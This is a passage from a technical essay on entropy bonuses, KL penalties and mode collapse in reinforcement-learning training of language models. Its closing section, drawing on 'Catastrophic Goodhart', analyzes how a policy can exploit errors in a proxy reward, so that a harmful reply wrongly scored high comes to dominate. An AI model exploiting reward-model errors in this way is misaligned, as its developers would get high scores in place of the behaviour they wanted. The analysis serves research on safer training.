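This preference makes sense if the scores are accurate, because the model chooses its wording as well as its meaning and can score 2 with the uneven meaning by phrasing it well. It makes much less sense if the variation comes from the scorer, for instance because bullet points change a reward model's score on one topic but not on another. The model would then favour a meaning because its scores are erratic.

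Another developer might average the rewards over phrasings first and then apply the Gibbs formula to meanings. Each meaning then gets probability 1/2 at every β. The two developers have the same reference policy, scores and temperature, but get different policies because they listed the outcomes differently. Halpern and Koller's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only constraints that both vocabularies can express, and a reward that depends on wording can't be expressed in terms of meanings.

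Averaging also lowers the expected reward. At β = 1, the policy over strings has an expected reward of 1.46, while the policy over meanings, which takes its phrasings from the reference, has an expected reward of 1. A compromise is to choose the meaning by average reward and then apply the Gibbs formula to the phrasings within it. The meanings keep their equal shares and the expected reward is 1.38, but the developer has to specify which differences are only in phrasing.

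### Redundant actions and many paths

Robots and game-playing agents have duplicated alternatives too. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) placed an agent in the bottom right corner of a grid of four rooms and rewarded it for reaching the top left corner within 100 steps. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but its list of actions contained n copies of "right". They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method with an entropy bonus. As n increased, the agent stopped reaching the goal and wandered near its starting point. With 35 copies, a policy that picks each of the 38 actions with equal probability moves right 92% of the time, and an agent that never reaches the goal earns no reward that could correct this.

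Their remedy measures variety in where the agent ends up. The bonus replaces −log π(a) with minus the logarithm of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next position. To find these duplicates, they trained a network to predict the agent's action from its positions before and after the move. Actions the network could not distinguish counted as one. With this change, the agent reached the goal. The remedy also helped simulated robots when rewards were rare, but made little difference when rewards were frequent.

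Baram and colleagues built the grid to show the effect, so it is weak evidence of how often duplicates do harm in practice. A KL penalty would also work here if the reference policy gave "right" a probability of 1/4 and split that probability among the copies.

The same effect arises when an agent builds something step by step. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an entropy bonus over whole sequences of steps favours results that the agent can reach in many ways. An object made of three different parts, added in any order, has six assembly sequences, while an object made of three identical parts has one. If both earn the same reward, the agent builds the first with probability 6/7. This is a serious fault in a search for molecules that bind to a protein, where the order of assembly does not matter.

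*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describe a correction. The designer picks a backward distribution, which gives the probability of each possible previous stage for each partly built object. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the sequence's share of the finished object, and the shares for each object add up to one. The designer then adds β times the logarithm of the share to the reward. The sequences that build an object then have a total weight of exp(r/β), however many there are.

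The regrouping result applies here too, with the backward distribution acting as a reference policy that divides each object's probability among its sequences. The designer can choose any backward distribution because every division gives the finished objects the same probabilities. One option gives all possible previous stages equal probability. Another weights each one by the number of ways to reach it, which makes all sequences for an object equally probable and maximizes entropy over sequences.

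A language model generates text from left to right, so only one sequence of steps produces each token string, and strings need no such correction. The correction is still needed when outcomes are described as meanings, because many strings can express the same meaning.

### Ways to write a rotation

A robot's designer also has to choose which numbers describe its movements. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schuck, Samy and Schoellig, 2025) tests several choices for rotations in three dimensions. A rotation can be written as a matrix of nine numbers, a quaternion of four, three Euler angles (successive turns about three axes), or a tangent vector, whose direction gives the axis and whose length gives the angle. Each can describe either a target orientation or a change from the current one.

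In their simplest task, a simulated agent had 50 steps to turn to a given orientation. With dense rewards, it lost points at each step in proportion to the remaining angle. With sparse rewards, it lost one point for every step spent more than 0.1 radians from the goal. They trained 50 agents for each combination, using SAC, which has an entropy bonus, and TD3, which doesn't. Four of the eight descriptions show the pattern in the average scores:

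| Description | SAC, dense | TD3, dense | SAC, sparse | TD3, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, absolute | −4.7 | −4.7 | −29.4 | −6.4 |
| Quaternion, absolute | −5.0 | −5.3 | −30.2 | −9.2 |
| Tangent vector, relative | −2.9 | −3.5 | −7.9 | −6.9 |
| Euler angles, relative | −5.8 | −7.4 | −15.7 | −31.2 |

With dense rewards, the two methods scored about the same for matrices and quaternions. With sparse rewards, SAC did far worse, which Schuck and colleagues attribute to the entropy bonus. SAC adds random noise to the network's output numbers, and the environment then converts the result into a valid rotation. For a quaternion, this means rescaling the four numbers to length one. Sideways noise of 0.2 tilts a vector of length 0.5 by 22 degrees, but one of length 2 by only 6. The bonus is for widely spread numbers, so the network can earn it by making its outputs large, even though the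 actual rotations then vary less. When Schuck and colleagues strengthened the bonus, the outputs grew, but the matrix and quaternion actions did not become more diverse.

The comparison with TD3 doesn't isolate the entropy bonus, because the two methods also explore differently and convert their outputs at different stages. Some descriptions are also harder to learn. On a harder pick-and-place task, TD3, which has no entropy bonus, succeeded 69.8% of the time with relative tangent vectors and 32.3% with Euler angles. With SAC and dense rewards on nine standard robot-arm tasks, the gaps between the better descriptions were narrow. The experiments with a stronger bonus are better evidence that entropy in the numbers describing a robot's movements can differ from variety in the movements themselves.

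### Token entropy and variety of meaning

Similarly, a language model's token entropy can be higher without its outputs varying more in meaning. A model that sometimes writes "so" and sometimes "therefore" has higher token entropy than one that always writes "so", but its reasoning is no more varied.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) measures how closely token entropy is related to variety in meaning. It uses an encoder to turn several replies to the same prompt into vectors, and measures variety as the average distance between them. In a regression across tasks and models, one extra unit of entropy per token was associated with 0.69 more units of variety in models before fine-tuning and 2.01 more in fine-tuned models. The same token entropy can therefore accompany very different amounts of variety, so a developer who holds token entropy constant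 during training may still change how varied the replies are.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) measure entropy over meanings. They sample several solutions to a mathematics problem, group those with the same final answer, and compute the entropy of the groups. If one answer has probability 0.75 and another has 0.25, the semantic entropy is 0.56 nats, however differently the solutions are written.

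Their method, SENT, doesn't reward this quantity. It uses semantic entropy to sort the training problems, so that the model starts with those on which its answers mostly agree. It also applies a KL penalty to the tokens where the model is most certain. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing 8, 16 or 32 solutions per problem:

| Training | At least one solution correct (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
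|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 37.8 |
| Standard reward training | 61.6 | 34.9 |
| With a token-entropy bonus | 65.3 | 40.8 |
| SENT | 68.6 | 44.0 |

The token-entropy bonus helped here, and SENT helped more. But SENT changes both the order of the problems and the penalty, so these scores don't show that entropy over meanings makes a better bonus. It would make a bad one when responses are grouped by final answer. A problem with one correct answer has zero semantic entropy when the model always solves it, so rewarding higher semantic entropy would mean rewarding wrong answers. Variety in solution methods might help, but grouping by final answer doesn't measure it.

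*DyJR* (2026) compares a token-entropy bonus with a method aimed more directly at solutions, which keeps the model close to its own recent successful attempts. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 29.8% with standard training, 29.7% with the entropy bonus and 34.1% with the other method. The comparison did not exhaustively test different strengths of the bonus. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a smaller pilot in which a token-entropy bonus and a novelty bonus tied at their best, each solving 28.0% of a set of hard olympiad problems within 32 attempts. The model with the entropy bonus got worse after the fifth training step, while the model with the novelty bonus trained stably through the twentieth.

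The value of variety also depends on the task. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests a bonus for solutions that the original model finds improbable. The bonus improved results on the number puzzle Countdown but lowered them on the MATH500 problem set. Across other datasets, it worked better than the opposite adjustment when problems had many distinct correct solutions, and worse when they had few.

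### Choosing the description

Some defenders of MaxEnt accept that its answers depend on the description. Jaeger reports that Paris and Vencovská, whose theorem singles out MaxEnt, regard the choice between "life" and "plant life or animal life" as relevant information in itself. Halpern and Koller agree in part, since a designer's vocabulary often reflects beliefs about the world. But they object with an example of two agents that have different sensors and have not yet observed anything. It would be strange if the agents disagreed about the distance to a tree just because their sensors differed, and stranger if they swapped opinions when they swapped sensors.

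A language model's tokens are like these sensors. By default, every token in its vocabulary is a possible action, and Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes. Developers choose the tokens mainly so that common text takes few of them, and that choice has little to do with which differences between replies matter to people. Some researchers instead train models to choose among a smaller set of learned, more abstract actions, but so far only at moderate scale.

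In *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through*, Grünwald (2000) argues that reading MaxEnt as a game avoids representation dependence in many cases. The forecasting game suggests how. A forecaster who will be scored on whether an object is colourful should announce a probability of 1/2. One who will be scored on all eight combinations of red, blue and green should announce 1/8 for each, which implies 7/8 for colourful. The two forecasts are for different questions, and what is scored determines which list of outcomes to use.

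A policy's purpose can determine which outputs count as the same outcome. Two programs that behave identically are the same outcome for a programmer who only wants working code, but they may be quite different for someone who has to maintain it. For someone who asks for a poem, the wording is most of what matters. No single description of outcomes is right for all three, so a developer who wants variety in meaning needs a rule for grouping outputs that can change with the request.

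In practice the rule is often a similarity score. *SD-E²* (2026) rewards a model for semantically different solutions, using a small sentence encoder to compare them. The similarity threshold is 0.80 by default and ranges from 0.75 to 0.85 across the training runs. The encoder's training and the choice of threshold therefore determine what counts as a different idea.

Similarity scores need not produce a consistent list of distinct meanings. Suppose replies A and B have a similarity of 0.82, as do B and C, while A and C have only 0.70. At a threshold of 0.80, B counts as the same as A and as C, but A and C count as different. If the developer merges A with B, an entropy bonus over meanings gives C half of the probability. If the developer merges B with C instead, A gets half. At a threshold of 0.85, all three count as different and each gets a third.

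## Why tuned models lose variety

Training with the MaxEnt formula can still leave a model with little variety, even though MaxEnt picks the most spread-out distribution that meets its constraints. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues in a short proof that the resulting Gibbs policy cannot collapse onto a few outputs, because it gives every output some probability if the reference policy does. But some of those outputs can be so improbable that nobody will ever see them.

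Tuned models often lose variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After ordinary reward training, the model was much more likely to prove a theorem on its first attempt. But when both models had 16 or more attempts at each theorem, the untuned model proved more of them. For one theorem, the tuned model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

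A tuned model may lack variety because its target is narrow. Even a perfectly trained model would then lack variety, and the developer has to change the reward or the penalty. Alternatively, the target may be varied but training may fail to reach it, in which case the developer has to change the training method.

A fall in entropy is not enough to show that anything useful has gone. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a policy with accuracy ρ into three parts:

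H(π) = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻

Here h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, H⁺ is the entropy among right answers, and H⁻ is the entropy among wrong ones. The harmful loss is a fall in H⁺, but total entropy can also fall because accuracy rises. In their experiments, H⁻ was usually several times H⁺. If H⁺ is 20 nats and H⁻ is 60, raising accuracy from 30% to 90% halves the total entropy, from 48.6 nats to 24.3, even if the right answers keep the same relative probabilities.

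### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. They start from the property that makes the Gibbs policy satisfy Luce's axiom: the log ratio of two outputs is their reference log ratio plus 1/β times their difference in reward. If the reference policy finds two outputs equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the ratio depends only on β:

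| β | Odds in favour of the better output |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. With a learned reward, a gap of 0.1 may mean nothing. Two equally good poems might score 3.1 and 3.0, and the target would contain only one of them. An entropy bonus has the same problem.

When two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, they are equally likely at one value of β. In one of the paper's simulations, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer one had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula therefore gives β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the rarer output became the more likely one under the optimized policy when β was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10.

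When two outputs have equal rewards, the Gibbs policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference, whatever the value of β. If the reference writes one correct proof nine times as often as another, so does the Gibbs policy. Strict MaxEnt, which uses a uniform reference, would split the probability equally between the two proofs, giving an entropy of 0.693 nats, whereas minimum relative entropy keeps the 9 to 1 ratio, giving 0.325 nats. The expectation of variety comes from the strict version, and developers have good reasons not to use a uniform reference for text.

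GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. The 9-to-1 policy fails this demanding standard, even though it is no less varied among correct proofs than the model the developer started with.

### Extra reward for rare answers

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves the penalty alone and adjusts the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers, the one with the highest reference probability serves as an anchor z, and every good answer y then gets the reward

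r(z) + β(log π0(z) − log π0(y))

The last term cancels π0(y) in the Gibbs formula, so all good answers become equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. The adjustment can be tiny. At β = 0.001, a correct proof nine times rarer than the anchor gets an extra reward of 0.0022.

In the first test of MARA on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B had to output 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either. With the ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers in all but one run. With MARA, it produced both about equally often in many runs.

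This experiment is weaker evidence that the target is narrow than it looks. The numbers 1 and 2 earn the same reward, so the Gibbs policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every value of β. The reference model preferred 1, and most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some settled on 2. Training must have failed to reach the target in those runs, and probably in many of the others.

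For open-ended chat they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward. They then scored it on new prompts with a different reward model, counted how many functionally different replies it gave, and measured how far apart the replies were in meaning. (GRPO and RLOO are two standard algorithms that compare each reply's reward with the rewards of other replies to the same prompt.)

| Training | Reward on new prompts | Different replies | Variety of meaning |
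|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, penalty on KL(π‖π0) | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, penalty on KL(π0‖π) | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Standard errors are about 0.25 in the third column, so only the last row clearly differs from the others in that column. No method restored the original variety of meaning. Ordinary training also removed few distinct replies here, so MARA had little to restore.

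In a drug discovery test, a chemical language model generated molecules meant to bind to a target protein and be possible to make. Across two versions of the reward and two quality thresholds, MARA produced 4 to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the baseline, for example 6,834 instead of 6,569. It did no better than the baseline on a coarser measure, the number of clearly different families of molecules.

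Weighting all good answers equally also has the same problems as a uniform reference. Correct proofs with pointless extra steps vastly outnumber short ones, so a policy that made every correct string equally likely would mostly write padded ones. In practice, training never reaches that point, because only answers the model samples can earn the extra reward.

### Drift under gradient ascent

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give a different explanation. They consider a policy that stores a number zᵢ for each outcome and makes its probability pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ). Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes zᵢ at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. The log ratio of two outcomes therefore changes at the rate

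pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)

If both outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gains on the other, simply because the model samples it more often.

For a small case we can solve these equations exactly. A model gives a wrong answer half the time, right answer X 30% of the time and right answer Y 20% of the time. As accuracy improves, X takes over:

| Accuracy | X's share of the right answers |
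|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

The Gibbs policy would keep X's share at 60% throughout.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that expected reward itself causes the collapse, whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty the developer adds. Their proof covers only expected reward with no penalty, so it doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Once the objective includes β KL(π‖π0), the penalty counteracts the collapse, and the Gibbs policy is the only policy with no zero probabilities at which the ratios stop changing. Expected reward also doesn't favour X over Y, since every policy that is always right earns the same reward. The drift comes from how gradient ascent updates the policy. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of each step by KL divergence, changes zᵢ at the rate rᵢ − r̄ and leaves X's share at 60%. The result is best read as a description of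 ordinary training without an entropy bonus or KL penalty.

The paper's grid experiment fits this reading. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. With an entropy bonus over whole paths, the target policy reaches the first destination 83% of the time. The policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus went there nearly every time.

Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the current batch. Without a KL penalty, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so an outcome with reward 1 appears twice as often as one with reward 0.5. This target is not a Gibbs policy in the original reward. They tested it, with a KL penalty added, on HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks a model for the different hypotheses that fit some data. The scores are the percentage of valid hypotheses that the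 model found:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean formulas | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These large gains came on tasks where the researchers could list every valid answer and recognize duplicates automatically. In drug discovery, the method raised the number of high-scoring molecules from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on another. The same baseline algorithm found 5,433 molecules on GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the second task, so the two papers' gains are not comparable.

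### When the model cannot represent the target

The second cause of lost variety is clearest when rewards are pass-or-fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the Gibbs policy then approaches the filtered model as β falls, and that the total variation distance between the two equals the Gibbs policy's failure rate. If the reference passes half the time, this distance is below 0.0001 at β = 0.1, so lowering β further to 0.001 hardly changes the target.

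It does weaken the pull toward that target. Dymetman uses an example with five outputs, of which the first three pass:

| Policy | Five probabilities | Pass rate | Distance from filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Varied policy | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Narrow policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

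The varied policy is the filtered model with a 7% error rate. The narrow policy gives the third output most of the time and passes slightly more often. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.22 nats, compared with 0.44 for the varied policy. Its reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 0.78β larger, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

The filtered model beats both, so this preference matters only if a neural network can't represent the filtered model exactly. It may be unable to, because giving all passing strings their correct proportions requires computing at every token how likely each continuation is to end in a pass. Memorizing one passing string is much easier. Dymetman argues that with a small β, training will give up almost any amount of variety for a slightly higher pass rate.

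A toy experiment shows the effect. The outputs are strings of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a string passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 strings pass, as do about 35% of the reference model's samples. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle token, so it can't match the last token to the first directly. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one string, 000. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats, while the trained model's fell to 0.04 at the smallest β.

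Dymetman points out that the same limited model can get much closer to the filtered model. The best fit found has a total variation distance of 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the collapsed policy. But a closer fit can lower the pass rate. The policy that minimizes KL(filtered‖π) passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the untrained reference, so a developer who wants passing strings would not choose it.

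The last step of the collapse, from three strings to one, also has a different cause. The limited model can represent a policy that chooses its first token in any proportions and then always repeats it. Such a policy passes every time, and with the reference proportions it is closer to the reference than a policy that always writes 000. The training objective is therefore higher for three strings than for one at every β. Gradient ascent failed to find the better policy, probably because the difference in the objective is a small multiple of β. Dymetman reports a similar failure for a model that can represent any policy. Starting from a solution for a larger β reduced the collapse considerably, so a developer may keep more variety by lowering β gradually.

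### Aiming at the filtered model directly

Kruszewski and colleagues train toward the filtered model instead of the Gibbs policy. They can't minimize KL(π‖filtered) because it is infinite for any model that ever makes a mistake. KL(filtered‖π) is finite, and it heavily penalizes a model for dropping a correct answer that the reference gives. A family of measures called α-divergences lies between these two, with α near 0 preserving variety and α near 1 favouring accuracy.

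The experiments used 10,000 theorems for training and 200 others for testing, with up to 256 attempts at each. With α = 0.25, the model proved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method tested, and its first-attempt accuracy was still considerably higher than the untuned model's. With α at 0.995 or more, first-attempt accuracy matched that of the best reward-training methods, and coverage was usually somewhat better. Models that used a wider range of lemmas tended to prove more theorems within 256 attempts but fewer on the first.

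Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and that the choice of divergence causes the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. In the published version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they blame the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

For pass-or-fail rewards, a calculation supports Kruszewski and colleagues. The Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β) on every problem. If the reference model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of proving it at least once in 256 attempts. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy proves the same theorem in 99.5% of attempts. The Gibbs policy can't do worse than the reference model on any problem, for any number of attempts. So when a tuned model solves fewer problems than the reference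 model, it has failed to match the Gibbs policy, either on the training problems or in generalising to new ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the target can be narrow when a reward model gives graded rewards. Their argument is strongest when β is small and the differences in score are small and meaningless.

The Lean results are less clear evidence about the divergence itself. Kruszewski and colleagues set β to zero in most of the ordinary reward training they used for comparison, so those runs had no Gibbs policy as a target. One GRPO run with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) lost the ability to prove only three theorems, as did the model with α = 0.25. GRPO without the penalty lost the ability to prove many more. Much of the damage may therefore come from leaving out the penalty. All the tests also used the same base model and the same kind of task.

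### What current training aims at

Leaving out the penalty has become common in published work on reasoning. The usual reason is that the penalty holds back long chains of reasoning more than necessary. Dymetman names two 2025 methods whose designers advocate leaving it out, DAPO and the one in *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training*. Kruszewski and colleagues omit it too, following the latter paper and one from Mistral AI. Jiang and colleagues also dropped it in the experiments on entropy bonuses described earlier. According to Huang, Yan and colleagues, MaxRL, a 2026 method that maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate, has no reference policy in its objective.

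With pass-or-fail rewards, training without the penalty could in principle still reach the filtered model by repeating ideal updates from the reference model. Huang, Yan and colleagues show that each such update multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, which preserves the ratios between those probabilities.

Real updates rely on random samples, however, and without a fixed reference nothing corrects the errors. If two right answers each start with half the probability, chance might move them to 60% and 40%, in either direction. The average over both possibilities is still an even split, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in either case. The next update starts from the new split, so the errors accumulate. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, even though a single update can raise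 it. The effect doesn't require a preference for common answers. When the researchers penalized every sample, so that common answers were penalized most often, they still saw occasional large drops in entropy, as the theory predicts.

One proposed penalty, β KL(π⁺‖π0⁺), applies only to correct answers, where π⁺ and π0⁺ are the policy and the reference conditioned on being correct. The reference conditioned this way earns the full reward and has zero penalty, so it is the exact optimum at every positive β. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this penalty at weight 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as the ordinary penalty at weight 0.3, with higher accuracy. The model trained without any penalty did better on problems like those in its training set but collapsed on a much harder competition set.

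Even developers who keep the KL penalty may not be aiming at the Gibbs policy. Nobody can add up KL(π‖π0) over every possible reply, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine two estimates, which they write for each token in terms of the ratio R = π0/π:

K1 = −log R

K3 = R − 1 − log R

Both estimates have the right average. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and a change in the model affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each sampled reply and how often the model produces that reply. The program captures only the change in how often each reply occurs if it subtracts the estimate from the reward, and only the change in the estimate if it adds the estimate to the loss, which it minimizes.

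The gradient of the K1 estimate averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss contributes only noise. GRPO popularized adding K3 to the loss. At each token, this gives the gradient of KL(π0‖π), which reverses the divergence's arguments.

| Setup | What training aims at |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The Gibbs policy |
| K1 in the loss | Highest reward, with extra noise |
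| K3 in the loss | Reward minus a penalty on KL(π0‖π) for each token |
| No KL penalty | Highest reward |

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy under a penalty on KL(π0‖π) over whole replies. It gives each reply y probability βπ0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two one-token replies are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, the better reply is 200 times as likely as the other under this formula, and 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely under the Gibbs policy. Under both policies, replies with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference.

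The choice of estimator and where it is placed affected training when Shah and colleagues tested two models on mathematics problems. Putting K1 in the loss often made training unstable, and putting K3 in the reward made it collapse. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores measure accuracy, not how close either setup came to its target. The correct gradient also requires samples from the current model. Large training runs often save time by using samples from a slightly older version, which makes the gradients biased for all four combinations.

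### Which variety to keep

A developer might want the model to keep the reference model's ratios between good answers, to give them equal weight, or to settle on the single best one. The right choice depends on what people will do with the answers.

If someone will read only one reply and the reward captures everything that matters, the model should give the best answer. With pass-or-fail rewards, there is often no single best answer, so any correct one will do.

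The reference model's ratios are worth keeping when the reward leaves something out. If two proofs both pass the checker, the one the reference model writes nine times as often is probably more conventional and easier to follow. Keeping the rarer proof possible may also help on a new theorem where the usual approach fails. But the 9 to 1 ratio may only reflect which proof appears in more textbooks.

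Giving good answers equal weight suits a person who wants a variety of them. If there are two good answers, ten draws will include both 65% of the time when one is nine times as likely as the other, and 99.8% of the time when they are equally likely. A chemist looking for drug candidates benefits from each new molecule but not from duplicates. But collecting different answers requires a rule for what counts as different, which is much easier to write for molecules than for essays.

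Sometimes the user asks for a distribution, for example by telling the model to choose 1 or 2 at random. No reward for individual replies can express that request, because either number is a good reply by itself. Minimum relative entropy can handle it if the developer adds a constraint that "1" and "2" be equally likely. If the reference policy is four times as likely to answer 1 as 2, meeting the constraint requires an extra reward of β log 4 for answering 2, which is the adjustment MARA makes.

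## What the Gibbs policy does when the reward is wrong

MaxEnt assumes that its constraints are true. If the reported average of 4.5 was a misprint, Jaynes's probabilities for the die are wrong, and no step in the calculation corrects them. Reward training routinely has this problem because a learned reward is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. The Gibbs policy exponentiates the proxy's errors along with the rest of the reward.

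### How far a probability can move

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β), and so does Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Dividing one by the other gives, for every output,

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

With R = 1, the factor exp(R/β) is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The lower bound means that the Gibbs policy gives nonzero probability to every output that the reference can produce. Suppose the reference gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 0 and everything else 1. At β = 0.1, the harmful reply still appears about once in 2.2 million replies.

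The upper bound is more worrying. Suppose a harmful reply has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 and everything else 0. The Gibbs policy gives this reply 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. The imaginary adversary in the worst-case argument can lower this reply's reward by at most β log(1/π0(y)), which drops below the error of 1 as β falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

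### Errors with heavy tails

If rewards are unbounded, the amplification is too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty still protects the developer. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Whether the penalty works depends mostly on how often the reference policy produces very large errors.

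A quantity X is heavy-tailed if

exp(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

so the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions have light tails, while lognormal distributions and power laws have heavy ones.

For a heavy-tailed reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference as small as one likes. The construction picks a threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. A reward of at least t with probability c/t adds at least about c to the average. The divergence is at most about

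(c/t) log(1/P(X > t))

and under heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero.

For example, suppose the reference's rewards start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x³, which gives an average of 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold | Replies above it | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
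| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

If the probability of exceeding x were exp(−x), the same construction would cost nearly 10 nats at every high threshold.

The result carries over to language models, because the reward depends only on the finished string and a model can in principle produce any distribution over strings. If the true utility has light tails, a policy this close to the reference has almost exactly the reference's utility, so the huge proxy reward comes entirely from error. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the Gibbs policy doesn't exist, because Z is infinite at every β, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

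"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome. In the last row of the table, 99.999% of replies fall below the threshold, in the same proportions as in the reference. The developer has gained nothing, but the harm is limited to what the other 0.001% of replies do.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility are much less damaging. Kwa and colleagues prove that the Gibbs policy's true utility then grows without limit as β falls, provided that utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. The policy reweights the reference by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so under independence it raises V exactly as much as it would if the reward had no error. The error only adds KL divergence from the reference. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, then at β = 0.5 the mean of each rises by 2, and the KL divergence is 4 nats instead of 2.

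Replacing the KL penalty with a filter doesn't remove the danger. With a filter, a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of utility and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average utility of the kept outputs returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each model. With the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, they also scored 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal for the generated texts and for the random strings under the smaller model. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, but the generated texts are closer to what a real reference policy produces.

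Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of replies would increase KL divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03.

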